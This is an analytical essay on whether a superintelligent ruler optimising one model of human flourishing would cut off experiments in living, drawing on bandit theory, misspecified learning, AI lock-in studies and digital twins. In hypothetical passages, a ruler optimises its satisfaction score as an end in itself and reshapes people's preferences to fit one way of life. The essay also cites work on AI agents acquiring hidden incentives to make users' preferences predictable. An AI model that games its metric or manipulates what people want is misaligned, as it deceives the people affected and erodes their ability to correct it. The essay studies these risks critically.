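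To detect adaptation, researchers need something like Mill's competent judges, such as villagers who have worked in a city, including both those who came home and those who stayed in the city. Galbraith and colleagues interviewed household heads living in the villages, so their averages leave out people who had moved away.

Such judges have limits too. Someone may leave a village she loves because it has no doctor, and her leaving is evidence more about medicine than about village life. Another may go home because the only city life open to her was a bad job and a shared room. Researchers can ask people why they moved. They can also look at health, child deaths and other outcomes that don't depend on anybody's expectations, although a person can be healthy and still waste her life.

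## How optimising one model of flourishing can stop the learning

Most past trials of a new way of life began because somebody expected more from it than their neighbours did. A superintelligent ruler that controlled everyone's circumstances would begin a trial only if its own model of flourishing implied that the trial was worthwhile. If that model is wrong about a way of life, it can also be wrong about whether that way of life is worth testing.

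### The price of finding out

Suppose everyone lives life A, which people know to be worth 0.6 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody lives life B, which has a 20 percent chance of being worth 0.9 a year and an 80 percent chance of 0.3, so its expected value is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. Trying B for one year would reveal its true value. A ruler that picks the life with the higher expected value each year will keep everyone in A and never learn whether B is better.

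Trying B would be exploration, which means choosing an option that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. If everyone spends a year in B, the expected loss is 0.6 − 0.42, or 0.18 per person. Afterwards, everyone goes back to A if B is bad, or stays in B if it is good and gains 0.3 in each later year. B has a one in five chance of being good, so the expected value of the information is 0.06 per person in each later year, which makes up for the initial loss after three of those years.

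Not everyone has to go. If 1 percent of people try B and the rest can use the lesson, the cost falls a hundredfold, to 0.0018 a head, while the gain stays the same. The trial then pays for itself in about eleven days. (Each person who goes still expects to lose 0.18, so the saving is no comfort to her.)

The 20 percent is the ruler's prior, the probability it gives to B's being good before anyone has tried it. Lower priors change the sum a great deal:

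| Prior that B is good | Cost if everyone tries B, per head | Expected gain in each later year, per head | Years to pay if everyone tries | Years to pay if 1% try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.294 | 0.003 | 98 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.2994 | 0.0003 | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | never | never |

The loss rises only from 0.18 to 0.3, but the gain shrinks in proportion to the prior. A ruler that thinks B is almost certainly bad should still let a few people try it, because ten years is a short wait.

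A ruler with a prior of zero never runs a trial of B, even a small one, and learns nothing from people who try B without its help. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is zero. If a family lived B in secret for thirty years and flourished, the ruler would have to explain it as luck or a false report.

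One year is also a short trial. If B's value takes thirty years to become clear, as it did with the half-year workers' pensions, every loss in the table is thirty times larger. At a prior of 0.001, even the 1 percent trial then takes about 300 years to make up for its loss.

The example also assumes that B is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. Suppose instead that B is certain to be worth 0.9 to a fifth of people and 0.3 to the rest. A ruler that records only averages will measure B's value as 0.42 in a perfect trial and close it down. Letting that fifth stay in B would have gained the same 0.06 per person on average, without anyone else having to move.

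### Rational experimenters who give up

In practice, one trial rarely settles which option is better. Economists study learning from noisy results with the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. A gambler who always pulls the lever that has paid better so far may never discover that the other one is better. But each time she pulls the other lever to check, she may lose money.

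*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied this to a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), the question was whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth eventually, and in general the answer is no. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains that this is because experiments have an opportunity cost. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) states the result more broadly, for options whose results carry no information about one another. As long as the experimenter gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones, there is always some chance that she will settle on the worse option, and be right to do so given what she knows.

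Lives A and B can show how this happens. Suppose now that a year has a 0.6 chance of going well in A, and either a 0.9 or a 0.3 chance in B. A family that plans for its descendants as well as itself counts each year as worth 5 percent less than the one before. It should try B and stay for as long as the years go well. But if the first year goes badly, the chance that B is the better life falls from 20 percent to about 3.4 percent. The expected loss from a second year in B would be 0.28 good years. Even if that year were sure to settle the question, the expected gain over all later years would be only 0.20. So the family returns to A permanently. If B is in fact better, its first year still has a one in ten chance of going badly, and the family would then stay in the worse life even though it chose correctly given what it knew.

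Learning can also stop while the seller is still collecting data. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who knows that one of two formulas describes demand. In one of their examples, the chance that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. A seller who gives the second formula a two-thirds chance of being right, and always charges the price with the highest expected revenue, will charge exactly 1. At that price both formulas give a 0.5 chance of a sale, so the sales data can't show which formula is right and the seller's estimate never changes. The seller keeps charging 1, although the best price is about 0.78 if the first formula is right and 1.33 if the second is.

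A ruler could make the same mistake with people's lives. If it is unsure whether the residents of a town need more company or more solitude, it may give them all a moderate amount of company, at which both theories predict the same satisfaction. The survey results then match the prediction year after year without showing which theory is true. Once someone notices the problem, it can be fixed with little loss. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who follows either of two modified policies that avoid uninformative prices loses no more than a fixed total amount, however many customers come.

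A superintelligent ruler would probably be misled by bad luck less often than a single family, because it could have ten thousand families try B at once. They would rarely all be unlucky unless they shared a cause of bad luck, such as starting in the same drought or housing slump. The ruler is therefore most likely to give up too early on ways of life that take decades to judge and that only a few people in one place have tried.

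### When a policy produces its own evidence

Rothschild's seller has the truth on his list of possibilities but stops looking too soon. A misspecified model leaves the truth off the list, so no amount of data leads to it. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, work out what happens to someone who learns with such a model. She acts on her beliefs, observes the results and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If her behaviour settles down, it settles into what they call a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where her actions are the best ones given her belief, and her belief is whichever possibility on her list comes closest to the truth. Which possibility comes closest depends on the results she sees, and those depend on what she does.

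One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Neither has any effect, and each performance is an independent draw from the same bell curve. A below-average performance is on average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the next one is on average at the mean. So students seem to improve by 0.8 after criticism and to get worse by 0.8 after praise. The instructor's model leaves out this effect, known as regression to the mean, so she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and teaching ten thousand more students would only make her more certain. She then has a reason to criticise even some fairly good performances.

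A ruler that moves people into its favourite way of life after they have a bad year would see the same pattern. Most of them would have had a better year anyway, but the ruler would credit the move. It could discover its error by leaving some of them where they were, but if its model ignores luck, it would have no reason to.

The shared house in the town shows a subtler mistake. Half-year work alone lowered the score from 50 to 40 and a shared house alone lowered it to 45, but the two together raised it to 70. Suppose the ruler has seen every result except the one for the combination, and its model adds up the effects of work and housing separately. The model subtracts 10 points for half-year work and 5 for a shared house, which fits all the ruler's data perfectly but predicts 35 for the combination. The ruler therefore never allows the combination, so it never sees the result that would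 contradict the prediction.

Allowing a few trials may not be enough. Suppose nearly everyone lives in the usual way, a few people try one change, and a tenth as many try both. The version of the model that best fits all these results predicts about 41 for the combination, half-year work in a shared house, even though every such house has scored 70, because the single changes outnumber the combination. The ruler leaves things as they are because 41 is below the 50 for the usual way. As Esponda and Pouzo point out, someone with a misspecified model can hold wrong beliefs that depend on her own actions even if she never stops experimenting.

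A human statistician would notice that the prediction was off by 29 points every time and would change the model. A superintelligence could presumably do this too, but it would have to check whether its list of possibilities is wrong, which Bayes' rule alone does not do. A superintelligent ruler that is good at predicting measurable things will probably get much practice at such repairs. It will get less practice at repairing its model of flourishing, because a mistake about what is good for people may not show up as a failed prediction.

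### Four ways to stop learning about value

Suppose B is in fact worth 0.9. A ruler can fail to learn this in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

A superintelligence may assign zero probability to the truth. If its model caps the value of way of life B at 0.5, it sees no point in trying B. Its way of measuring lives is sound, and people who lived B anyway would score high. The remedy is to widen the range of possibilities it considers and reserve some probability for ones nobody has thought of.

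A wider range does not help if the score leaves out what is good in B. Suppose 0.4 of the 0.9 comes from not having to take orders, and the score doesn't count that. The ruler runs a fair trial, B scores 0.5, and the ruler closes it down. The ruler had reason to be unsure before the trial, but now it has evidence from ten thousand lives for the wrong conclusion. An observer who judged free labour in Haiti by sugar exports was in roughly the same position. More trials scored the same way would make the ruler more confident in its mistake. It needs a different kind of evidence, such as what people say about B or whether they leave when they can.

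Both of those rulers are mistaken by their own standards, since they want people to flourish and use the score to tell whether they do. A ruler whose final goal is the score itself could not be mistaken in this way. If residents protested that the score ignores independence, it would learn only that they say so, and perhaps that their protests will lower next year's figures. It might try thousands of ways of life to find the ones that score highest, and could run more experiments in living than any society in history, but no result could count against the score. Like the sect that explains every member's unhappiness as a lack of faith, this ruler would not revise its standard because people were unhappy, though it would need no such explanation.

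Finally, the ruler may change people to fit A. Instead of finding a better life for people whose lives in A score 0.6, it can teach them to want only what A provides, until their lives score 0.8. The scores may be accurate, because people really are more satisfied. But these are adaptive preferences on the scale of a whole society, and nobody is left outside the change to judge it. Someone who would once have done well in B might now do badly there, because what she wants has changed.

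A system that searches for higher satisfaction scores may end up changing what people want, without any plan to manipulate them, if that is easier than changing how they live. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites work by Krueger and others on how AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable. It also cites evidence that present systems can change people's opinions. In an experiment by Jakesch and others, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. In another, by Costello and others, short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

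These are changes of opinion on particular questions, which are very different from changes in what someone wants out of life. The second experiment also seems to have done people good. Every upbringing shapes preferences, and James Mill shaped his son's more deliberately than most. But John Stuart Mill could still read Wordsworth and meet people who had been brought up differently. If one system brought everyone up, people would find it much harder to notice what their upbringing had left out.

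### The reply from patience

An advocate of the ruler can say that all this describes a badly designed one. A well-designed ruler would be patient and uncertain about both value itself and which lives score highest, so it would have strong reasons to explore.

Patience alone can give a ruler reason to try B, even when B is unlikely to be good. Let D be the present value of one unit a year for ever, starting next year. If the prior that B is good is p, a full trial has an expected loss of 0.3 − 0.6p and an expected later gain of 0.3pD, so it is worth running if p exceeds 1/(D + 2). For a ruler that values each year 5 percent less than the one before, D is 19 and the threshold is about 4.8 percent. At 1 percent a year, D is 99 and the threshold is about 1 percent. If only one person in a hundred has to try B, that 1 percent threshold drops to about one in ten thousand. A human government that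 has to win an election in four years has much less reason to run a thirty-year trial than a ruler that expects to be there for the results.

A ruler that is uncertain about value, and so treats its score only as evidence of flourishing, can use a trial of B to test the score as well as B. If B scores 0.5 but the people who live it say it is the best life they have known and will not leave, the ruler has a reason to doubt the score. It also has a reason not to tamper with people's preferences, since that would make what they say and choose less reliable as evidence.

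This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an optimiser must be narrow-minded, because an agent that maximises something it is unsure about behaves quite differently from one that maximises a fixed score. But the reply assumes that the true theory of the good life is among those the ruler considers possible. A ruler that divides its confidence among five theories will explore to find out which is right, but its model is still misspecified if all five are wrong.

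Some disagreements about value may also be impossible to settle by trial. Suppose one theory holds that a contented life is good even if the person has never known an alternative, and another theory denies it. Both predict the same survey answers from contented people. Like the seller who charges 1, the ruler can't tell which theory is right from what it observes, but the seller could try another price. The ruler could give people alternatives and see whether they leave, but that would not settle what people's earlier contentment was worth, which is where the theories disagree.

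A patient ruler cannot try everything either. Gaus's example, with ten kinds of decision, gave 59,049 possible societies. If each needed 1 percent of the population for thirty years, the ruler could test a hundred at a time, and testing them all would take nearly 18,000 years. It would have to use its model to decide which ones to leave out, unless it could predict the results without anyone living in those societies.

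Exploration also ends once the ruler is confident that A is better than B. Since results can go out of date, the ruler has to remain somewhat uncertain, or set aside people and resources to retest ways of life whose value seems settled.

### What present AI systems do to variety

No superintelligent ruler exists, but many people now get advice, drafts and explanations from a handful of AI systems, and researchers have started to ask whether this makes people more alike. Their studies measure or model texts, opinions and skills, not lives. How much people's writing varies may not reflect how much their lives do.

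Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study whether chatbots and their users could lead each other into a lasting false belief. Lock-in means that one set of values or institutions has become very hard to change, and they extend the term to beliefs. In their mathematical model, one AI and a number of people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements, so anyone working alone would get to the truth. But the AI learns from people's opinions, and people learn from the AI, which they take to be an independent source. Someone who asks the AI therefore gets an answer that partly reflects her own earlier opinion, and counts it as new evidence. The AI then learns from her increased confidence.

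The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by how much the AI trusts each of them and by how much each of them trusts the AI. Everyone reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, and nobody does if it is more than 1. For a hundred people, trust of 0.1 in each direction gives exactly 1, so slightly more trust than that is enough to keep everyone from the truth. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere work against this failure. The result also depends on people never realising that the AI is repeating their own beliefs back to them.

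They then simulated the process with a hundred copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the simulated people consulted an authority that, unknown to them, only summarised what they had said. On every topic, opinions gathered near one end of the range. This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language as well as equations, but the participants were language models instructed how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence.

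Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 real conversations with 167,062 users, from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models for a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They concentrated on the 2.5 percent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5.

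Qiu and colleagues also looked at what happened when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since slow changes in the world should not suddenly bend the trend on that date. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not. They call this early-stage evidence and are not yet certain why the drops occurred. The models, from 2023 and early 2024, are long out of date. The study gives some reason to look for a feedback loop in newer systems, but it has not established one.

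Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model personal assistants that learn each user's values. A user's values move towards whatever currently works best in her society, but also towards the assistant's picture of her, which is always a little out of date. If circumstances change at a steady rate, she ends up a fixed distance behind them, proportional to (α + λ)/(λw), where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture, and w is how fast she learns from experience. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull she would be 20 steps behind, and with a pull of 0.5 she would be 120.

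She may not notice, because in the model people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, whether or not either of them fits the circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. If institutions also follow people's values, the whole society changes more slowly. When institutions respond as fast as people learn, the default pull cuts the pace of change from a half to a third of what outside pressure alone would produce. In the model, assistants that all carry the same values, chosen by their developer, make different communities more alike even when the communities have little influence on one another. This is the closest the model comes to a ruler with one account of flourishing.

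Their proposed remedy is an assistant that relaxes its pull when the user's values have fallen behind the best ones for her circumstances. To do that, it has to measure the gap, and an assistant that could measure it would already know most of what experiments in living are meant to discover. The model also counts any departure from what currently works in a society as a loss, so it would score someone who resisted growing cruelty as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary and make no ethical claim for their measure. Their result about delay is more useful than their remedy, because it holds for any assistant that learns only from its user's past.

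In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) model how AI might affect skills that people pass from one generation to the next. They build on a model by Joe Henrich, in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but in a large population a few happen to do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies them. Progress therefore depends on the spread of results as well as the average. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI raises the average and narrows the spread. Both effects are large for people who use AI as a substitute, letting it do most of the work, and smaller for those who use it as a complement, taking only suggestions.

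As an invented example, suppose a thousand people copy the best among them. The typical learner falls 5 points short, and the luckiest lands about 7.5 points above the typical one, so the best skill rises by 2.5 points a generation. In the main comparison by Zhong and colleagues, using AI as a substitute halves both the shortfall and the spread, so the best skill would rise by only about 1.2 points. Using AI as a complement reduces the shortfall by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent, which would give a rise of about 3.1 points. Yet in any one generation, the typical substitute user falls only 2.5 points short, compared with 4 for the typical complement user and 5 for the typical learner without AI. In the paper's own simulation, the population that uses AI as a substitute leads at first, and the population that uses it as a complement overtakes it after 18 generations.

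People copy whatever seems to be working for others, so using AI as a substitute takes over whenever everyone mixes freely. Using it as a complement can win only if people are divided into groups and learn mostly from members of their own group, which gives the groups with more variation time to pull ahead. In one simulation, it was enough for 85 percent of encounters to be within the group, but a broader set of runs required more than about 90 percent. This somewhat supports Hanson's view that new practices need insulation. But the model has a single scale of skill that everyone can read correctly, and people choosing how to live have no such scale. Zhong and colleagues also say the model lacks strong empirical validation, and that AI might speed up learning so much that skills reach a very high level before they stall.

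Less diversity does not always mean less novelty. Both Zhong and colleagues and Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, cite research by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individual writers' work more creative but also more alike. Ghafouri proposes an explanation, without new data. Language models favour common patterns and users tend to accept fluent answers, so work within a field becomes more uniform, which makes it easier for outsiders to understand and borrow. For example, a researcher working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that an AI-generated compound shares a component with one meant for cancer, because both descriptions now use the same terms.

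Ghafouri therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which novelty falls and then recovers as people combine ideas from different fields. The recovery depends on people selecting and reworking what the AI gives them, and novelty keeps falling if they merely accept it. The prediction is at least testable, because either a decline without a recovery or an immediate rise would refute it. It also has historical precedents, such as the printing press, which standardised texts before people put them to new use in the Scientific Revolution.

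Something similar could happen with ways of life. If towns everywhere described their working hours, housing and child care in the same terms, a family could more easily combine one town's winters off with another's shared kitchens. Ghafouri argues that people are unlikely to run out of material, because the world's stock of knowledge is far larger than anyone can search. That is plausible for ideas, but when people give up a way of life, only descriptions of it remain, mostly by people who did not know which details would matter later. Anyone who wanted to combine it with something else would first have to find people willing to live it again.

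## Predicting, simulating or reasoning in place of living

If a superintelligence could work out how an abandoned way of life would go today, nobody might need to live that way again to find out. Mill and Hayek both argued for letting people experiment, but accepted that enough knowledge would weaken their case.

### What Mill and Hayek concede

In *On Liberty*, Mill says that diversity of opinion is a good only until people are much more capable of recognising "all sides of the truth", and he then recommends experiments in living "while mankind are imperfect". So his case for experiments as a source of evidence could in principle stop applying, although he does not say that a ruler could reach that point on everyone else's behalf.

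Mill comes closer to saying so in his exception for peoples he thought not yet able to improve through discussion. He allows a despot to use any expedient on them, provided that they actually improve. He compares such peoples to children, whose parents know what adulthood is like because they have reached it. He likewise took for granted that some nations had already reached the condition towards which an Akbar would lead his subjects. Nobody has lived in the societies that a superintelligence might design, so it could not learn from anyone's example what living in them is like.

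Hayek makes a broader concession. In a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, part of which appeared separately as FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), he writes that there would be little case for liberty if there were "omniscient men" who knew everything that affects whether people get what they want now, and also what people will want in future. Hayek thinks nobody is close to knowing this much, and says the difference between what the wisest and the most ignorant person can use is insignificant compared with all the knowledge that a civilisation uses. A superintelligence might be able to use enough of that knowledge to make the difference significant.

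A post on Econlib (2017) objects that Hayek concedes too much, because a government that knows exactly what people want may still not give it to them. This is a good reason to fear a well-informed government, but it does not apply to a ruler that wants people to flourish.

Hayek also argues that liberty itself makes complete foresight impossible, because free people keep combining their knowledge and skills in unplanned ways and come to want things nobody wanted before. Greater intelligence does not obviously answer this argument, and a ruler could make its forecasts more accurate by preventing such changes. Hayek imagines a society that permits only what accepted knowledge recommends. Its members might learn to predict the results of everything they did and so avoid all disappointment. Their civilisation would then come to a standstill before it had exhausted its possibilities, because nothing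 would happen that could teach them anything new. So if a superintelligent ruler predicted its people's lives perfectly, that would not prove it understood people completely, since it might have confined them to the lives it understood.

### How accurate a forecast has to be

Even a superintelligence far from omniscient could be a better guide to how lives would go than human trials are. Trials take decades, attract unusual volunteers and often leave the founder to report the results. They also harm people, including some who never volunteered, such as the kibbutz infants who were tended by a near-stranger when they woke at night. A superintelligence that had read every surviving diary, medical file and court record would know how a great many lives had gone. It could use that knowledge to predict how most new ways of life would go, because they combine parts of old ones. If it could tell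 someone at the start how her way of life would turn out, it would be slow and cruel to let her spend thirty years finding out.

But the ruler can use both a forecast and a trial, so what matters is how much the trial adds to the forecast. Suppose again that life B has a 20 percent chance of being better than life A. If the ruler's forecasts are right 95 percent of the time, whether a life is good or bad, and it forecasts that B is bad, the chance that B is good falls to 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95), or 1.3 percent. If 1 percent of people then try B for a year, and everyone can use the result, the expected gain from using it still makes up for the expected loss from the trial in about nine months.

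| How often forecasts are right | Chance that B is good after a bad forecast | Time for the trial to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% | about 9 months |
| 99% | 0.25% | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | 0.025% | about 40 years |

A ruler of the whole world could cut the forty years to about five months by having only one person in ten thousand try B, which would still be about 800,000 people. Even if B took thirty years to judge, this smaller trial would make up for its loss in about twelve years. So trials keep some value until forecasts are very nearly perfect.

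The ruler is more likely to misjudge lives unlike any on record, especially if its model is misspecified, so it could wrongly reject a whole kind of life without noticing. Random mistakes would matter less, because the ruler does not need to find every good life. If it already knew of a thousand, it might lose little by wrongly rejecting one more.

The ruler also has to find out how reliable its forecasts are. People can discover that it wrongly approved a way of life by living that way, but its wrong rejections stay hidden because nobody tries what it rejects. Suppose it wants to be 95 percent sure that fewer than one in a thousand of the ways of life it rejects would have gone well. It would have to choose about 3,000 of them at random, have people try them, and find that none went well.

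### Reasoning about what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this does not help Fred by giving him box A. Yudkowsky extends the idea to humanity, whose coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, where those wishes agree.

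Fred is mistaken about a plain fact, and he could correct the mistake by opening the box. A full-time worker who wonders whether half-year work would suit her can't settle the question with such a simple check. Yudkowsky's account of the extrapolation allows for this. Ideally, he says, the AI would work out what a person's opinions would become if she gained new knowledge, thought for a year, and had fifty years of growing up. It would also have to work out how people would influence one another, since nobody grows up in isolation.

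But growing up for fifty years involves fifty years of experience, and a person would have different experiences as a nun than as a mother. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore depends on the results of lives that people have not lived. The AI could not work out those results by reasoning alone, so it would have to predict or simulate the lives.

Yudkowsky's proposal still leaves room for living. Where the AI cannot tell what people would come to want, it should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. It should also need much less certainty to prevent a loss than to push people towards something. For example, an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. The same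 rule would protect a way of life whose point the AI could not yet see. Yudkowsky doubts that there is one grand theory of what matters, and thinks people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want people to do more of the reasoning themselves. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes passages from MacAskill's book describing a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and can debate the nature of the good life. He thinks spending many centuries on this would be worthwhile before doing anything irreversible. If everybody lived the same way for those centuries, people would improve their arguments but gain little new evidence. MacAskill's version avoids this because he thinks keeping options open favours political experimentation and, if possible, more cultural diversity.

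Hayek, in the FEE essay, gives a reason why debate needs such experiments. He thinks new ideas come largely from people acting in new ways, and would stop coming if freedom covered only thought and speech. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill says the best moral arguments have only a weak influence on what people believe, and that the long reflection is meant to strengthen that influence. Robin Hanson, who wrote the Overcoming Bias post, doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. He fears that any authority strong enough to bring about a long reflection could end up freezing values itself.

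Reasoning is still useful for eliminating bad options. Anyone can calculate the half-year workers' pensions before they retire, and an AI could point out contradictions in someone's beliefs about the good life. But reasoning about how an unfamiliar life will feel can easily go wrong, as it did when kibbutz educators expected children to benefit from sleeping apart from their parents.

The problem is greater for experiences unlike any that people have had. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill write in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that there must be a vast range of these. Some would be hard to discover, and having others would mean becoming a different person. People cannot weigh such experiences without some evidence of what they are like, however long they debate.

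### Predicting particular people

Researchers already use language models to predict how particular people will answer questions. They give a model a great deal of information about one person and ask it to answer as that person would. They call such a model a digital twin.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes a study by Park and others, who built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins scored 85 percent at reproducing people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The score is the share of a person's answers that the twin matched, divided by the share she repeated herself two weeks later. If she repeated 80 percent, a twin that matched 68 percent would score 85 percent. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the study's twins scored 0.83 on the survey with the interview alone and 0.86 with the interview and other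 survey answers, compared with 0.74 for a model that had only demographic facts. Twins scored 0.80 on a personality test but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices instead of describing themselves.

Another project, Twin-2K-500, built digital twins of about two thousand people from their answers to more than 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), these twins were 71.7 percent accurate on average, or 87.7 percent of the human retest benchmark. They reproduced about half of the behavioural effects researchers tested.

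Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers scored a twin's accuracy by how far its answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 83 percent accurate.

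The twins were 74.8 percent accurate. But the same language model was 74.6 percent accurate when given only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 73.4 percent when given nothing about them. Random answers scored 62.9 percent. The 500 answers helped more with ranking people, for example by how keen they were to share an article. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model was given only the demographic facts. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about the same as the one between height and intelligence.

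The twins also differed from one another less than the real people did. If a way of life suited a fifth of people very well, a ruler that relied on such twins could conclude that it suited almost nobody.

Language models predict groups much better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, on new survey questions. Moving about 3.3 percent of Opus 5.5's predicted answers from one option to another would have made them match the real ones, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 5 and 4.7 percent for a small system built for the purpose. A government could learn a lot from forecasts this good. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. In many of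 its tests, the models' answers stayed close to the population average or to the models' own default.

Training a model to be helpful may make it a worse guide to how people behave. *Synthetic Personalities* cites research using the Psych-201 benchmark that found that the later stages of training make models behave less like humans.

All these tests concern people living in familiar ways. Peng and colleagues point out that earlier studies of twins used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. But even new survey questions go to people whose way of life is familiar. Models can predict the answers of European voters partly because they have learned from text by millions of people with similar jobs, families and worries. They have no such text for a way of life that nobody has tried.

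A perfect twin could also mislead the ruler. Take the woman whose rating of parenthood would rise from 40 to 90 if she had a child. An exact twin of her present self would answer 40. To predict the 90, the ruler would need a model of how having a child would change her, and comparing answers given two weeks apart cannot test such a model. Researchers could test it by making predictions about people who are about to have a child, change their religion or join a commune, and checking those predictions ten years later. They would also have to compare the predictions with what anyone could guess from a person's age and income.

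None of these results shows a limit on what a superintelligence could do. It might understand the brain well enough to predict how someone would respond to a life unlike any on record. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that existing tests mainly show how well digital twins reproduce people's answers, and do not establish how much research on real people the twins could replace. Even if a superintelligence scored far higher on such tests, the scores would not establish how far its predictions could replace experiments in living.

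### Simulated lives

A superintelligence could also simulate a life by computing, moment by moment, what happens to a detailed model of a person. This would have advantages that no human trial can match. At a thousand times normal speed, thirty years would take about eleven days. The ruler could also make two copies of one woman, give a child to only one of them, and compare how their lives went. No real person can live two lives from the same starting point. (The ruler would still have to decide how much each copy's ratings should count.)

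Whether anybody would be living those simulated lives depends on what consciousness requires. On one view, carrying out the right computations is enough. A simulation that reproduced everything in a woman's brain that makes her lonely would then contain someone who was lonely, so somebody would still go through the experiment. If nine in ten untried ways of life turn out badly, most of the simulated people would have bad lives. Unlike Mill's experimenters, they would not have volunteered. The ruler might switch off even the good lives once it had its answer.

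On another view, consciousness requires a living body, so the simulated woman would report that she was lonely without feeling anything. Her report could still be good evidence, because an exact simulation would give the same answer as the real woman. Simulation could then replace some trials without hurting anyone. But the ruler would have to know which view was right, and it could not find out by asking the simulated people, because they would give the same answers either way.

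Yudkowsky, discussing a version of this problem, says that people can imagine one another roughly without creating anybody, and that perhaps an AI could do something similar. He accepts that avoiding sentient simulations may limit how accurately the AI can predict individuals. It might still predict whole populations, for example by being 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with some proposal. That could be enough for drafting a constitution, but it would not be enough for advising a particular woman on whether to have a child. He also worries that leaving out sentient simulations might bias the results, including those about which simulations are sentient.

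The Forethought essay predicts that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years. If those simulations were conscious, one person could create about as many minds as there are people on Earth just to find out what she would think.

Simulated people would also have little power to correct whoever was studying them. Freed people in Haiti and Jamaica changed how others understood free labour partly by leaving the estates, but a simulated person cannot leave. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some past moral progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves, and that people could design digital minds to never complain. If a ruler kept only the simulations that ran smoothly, it could lose some of the most important evidence.

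### Whether reflection leads to one answer

When an AI proves a theorem in a formal language, a computer can check that every step follows from the axioms, so mathematicians do not have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof. An AI's account of the good life is different because people have not agreed on any axioms. A computer might confirm that some policy follows from hedonism, but not that hedonism is true.

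Agreement might partly substitute for trying different ways of life. If people started from very different views, reflected for long enough and all reached the same conclusion, that would be some reason to believe it. A ruler that could predict the conclusion might act on it without waiting for people to reach it.

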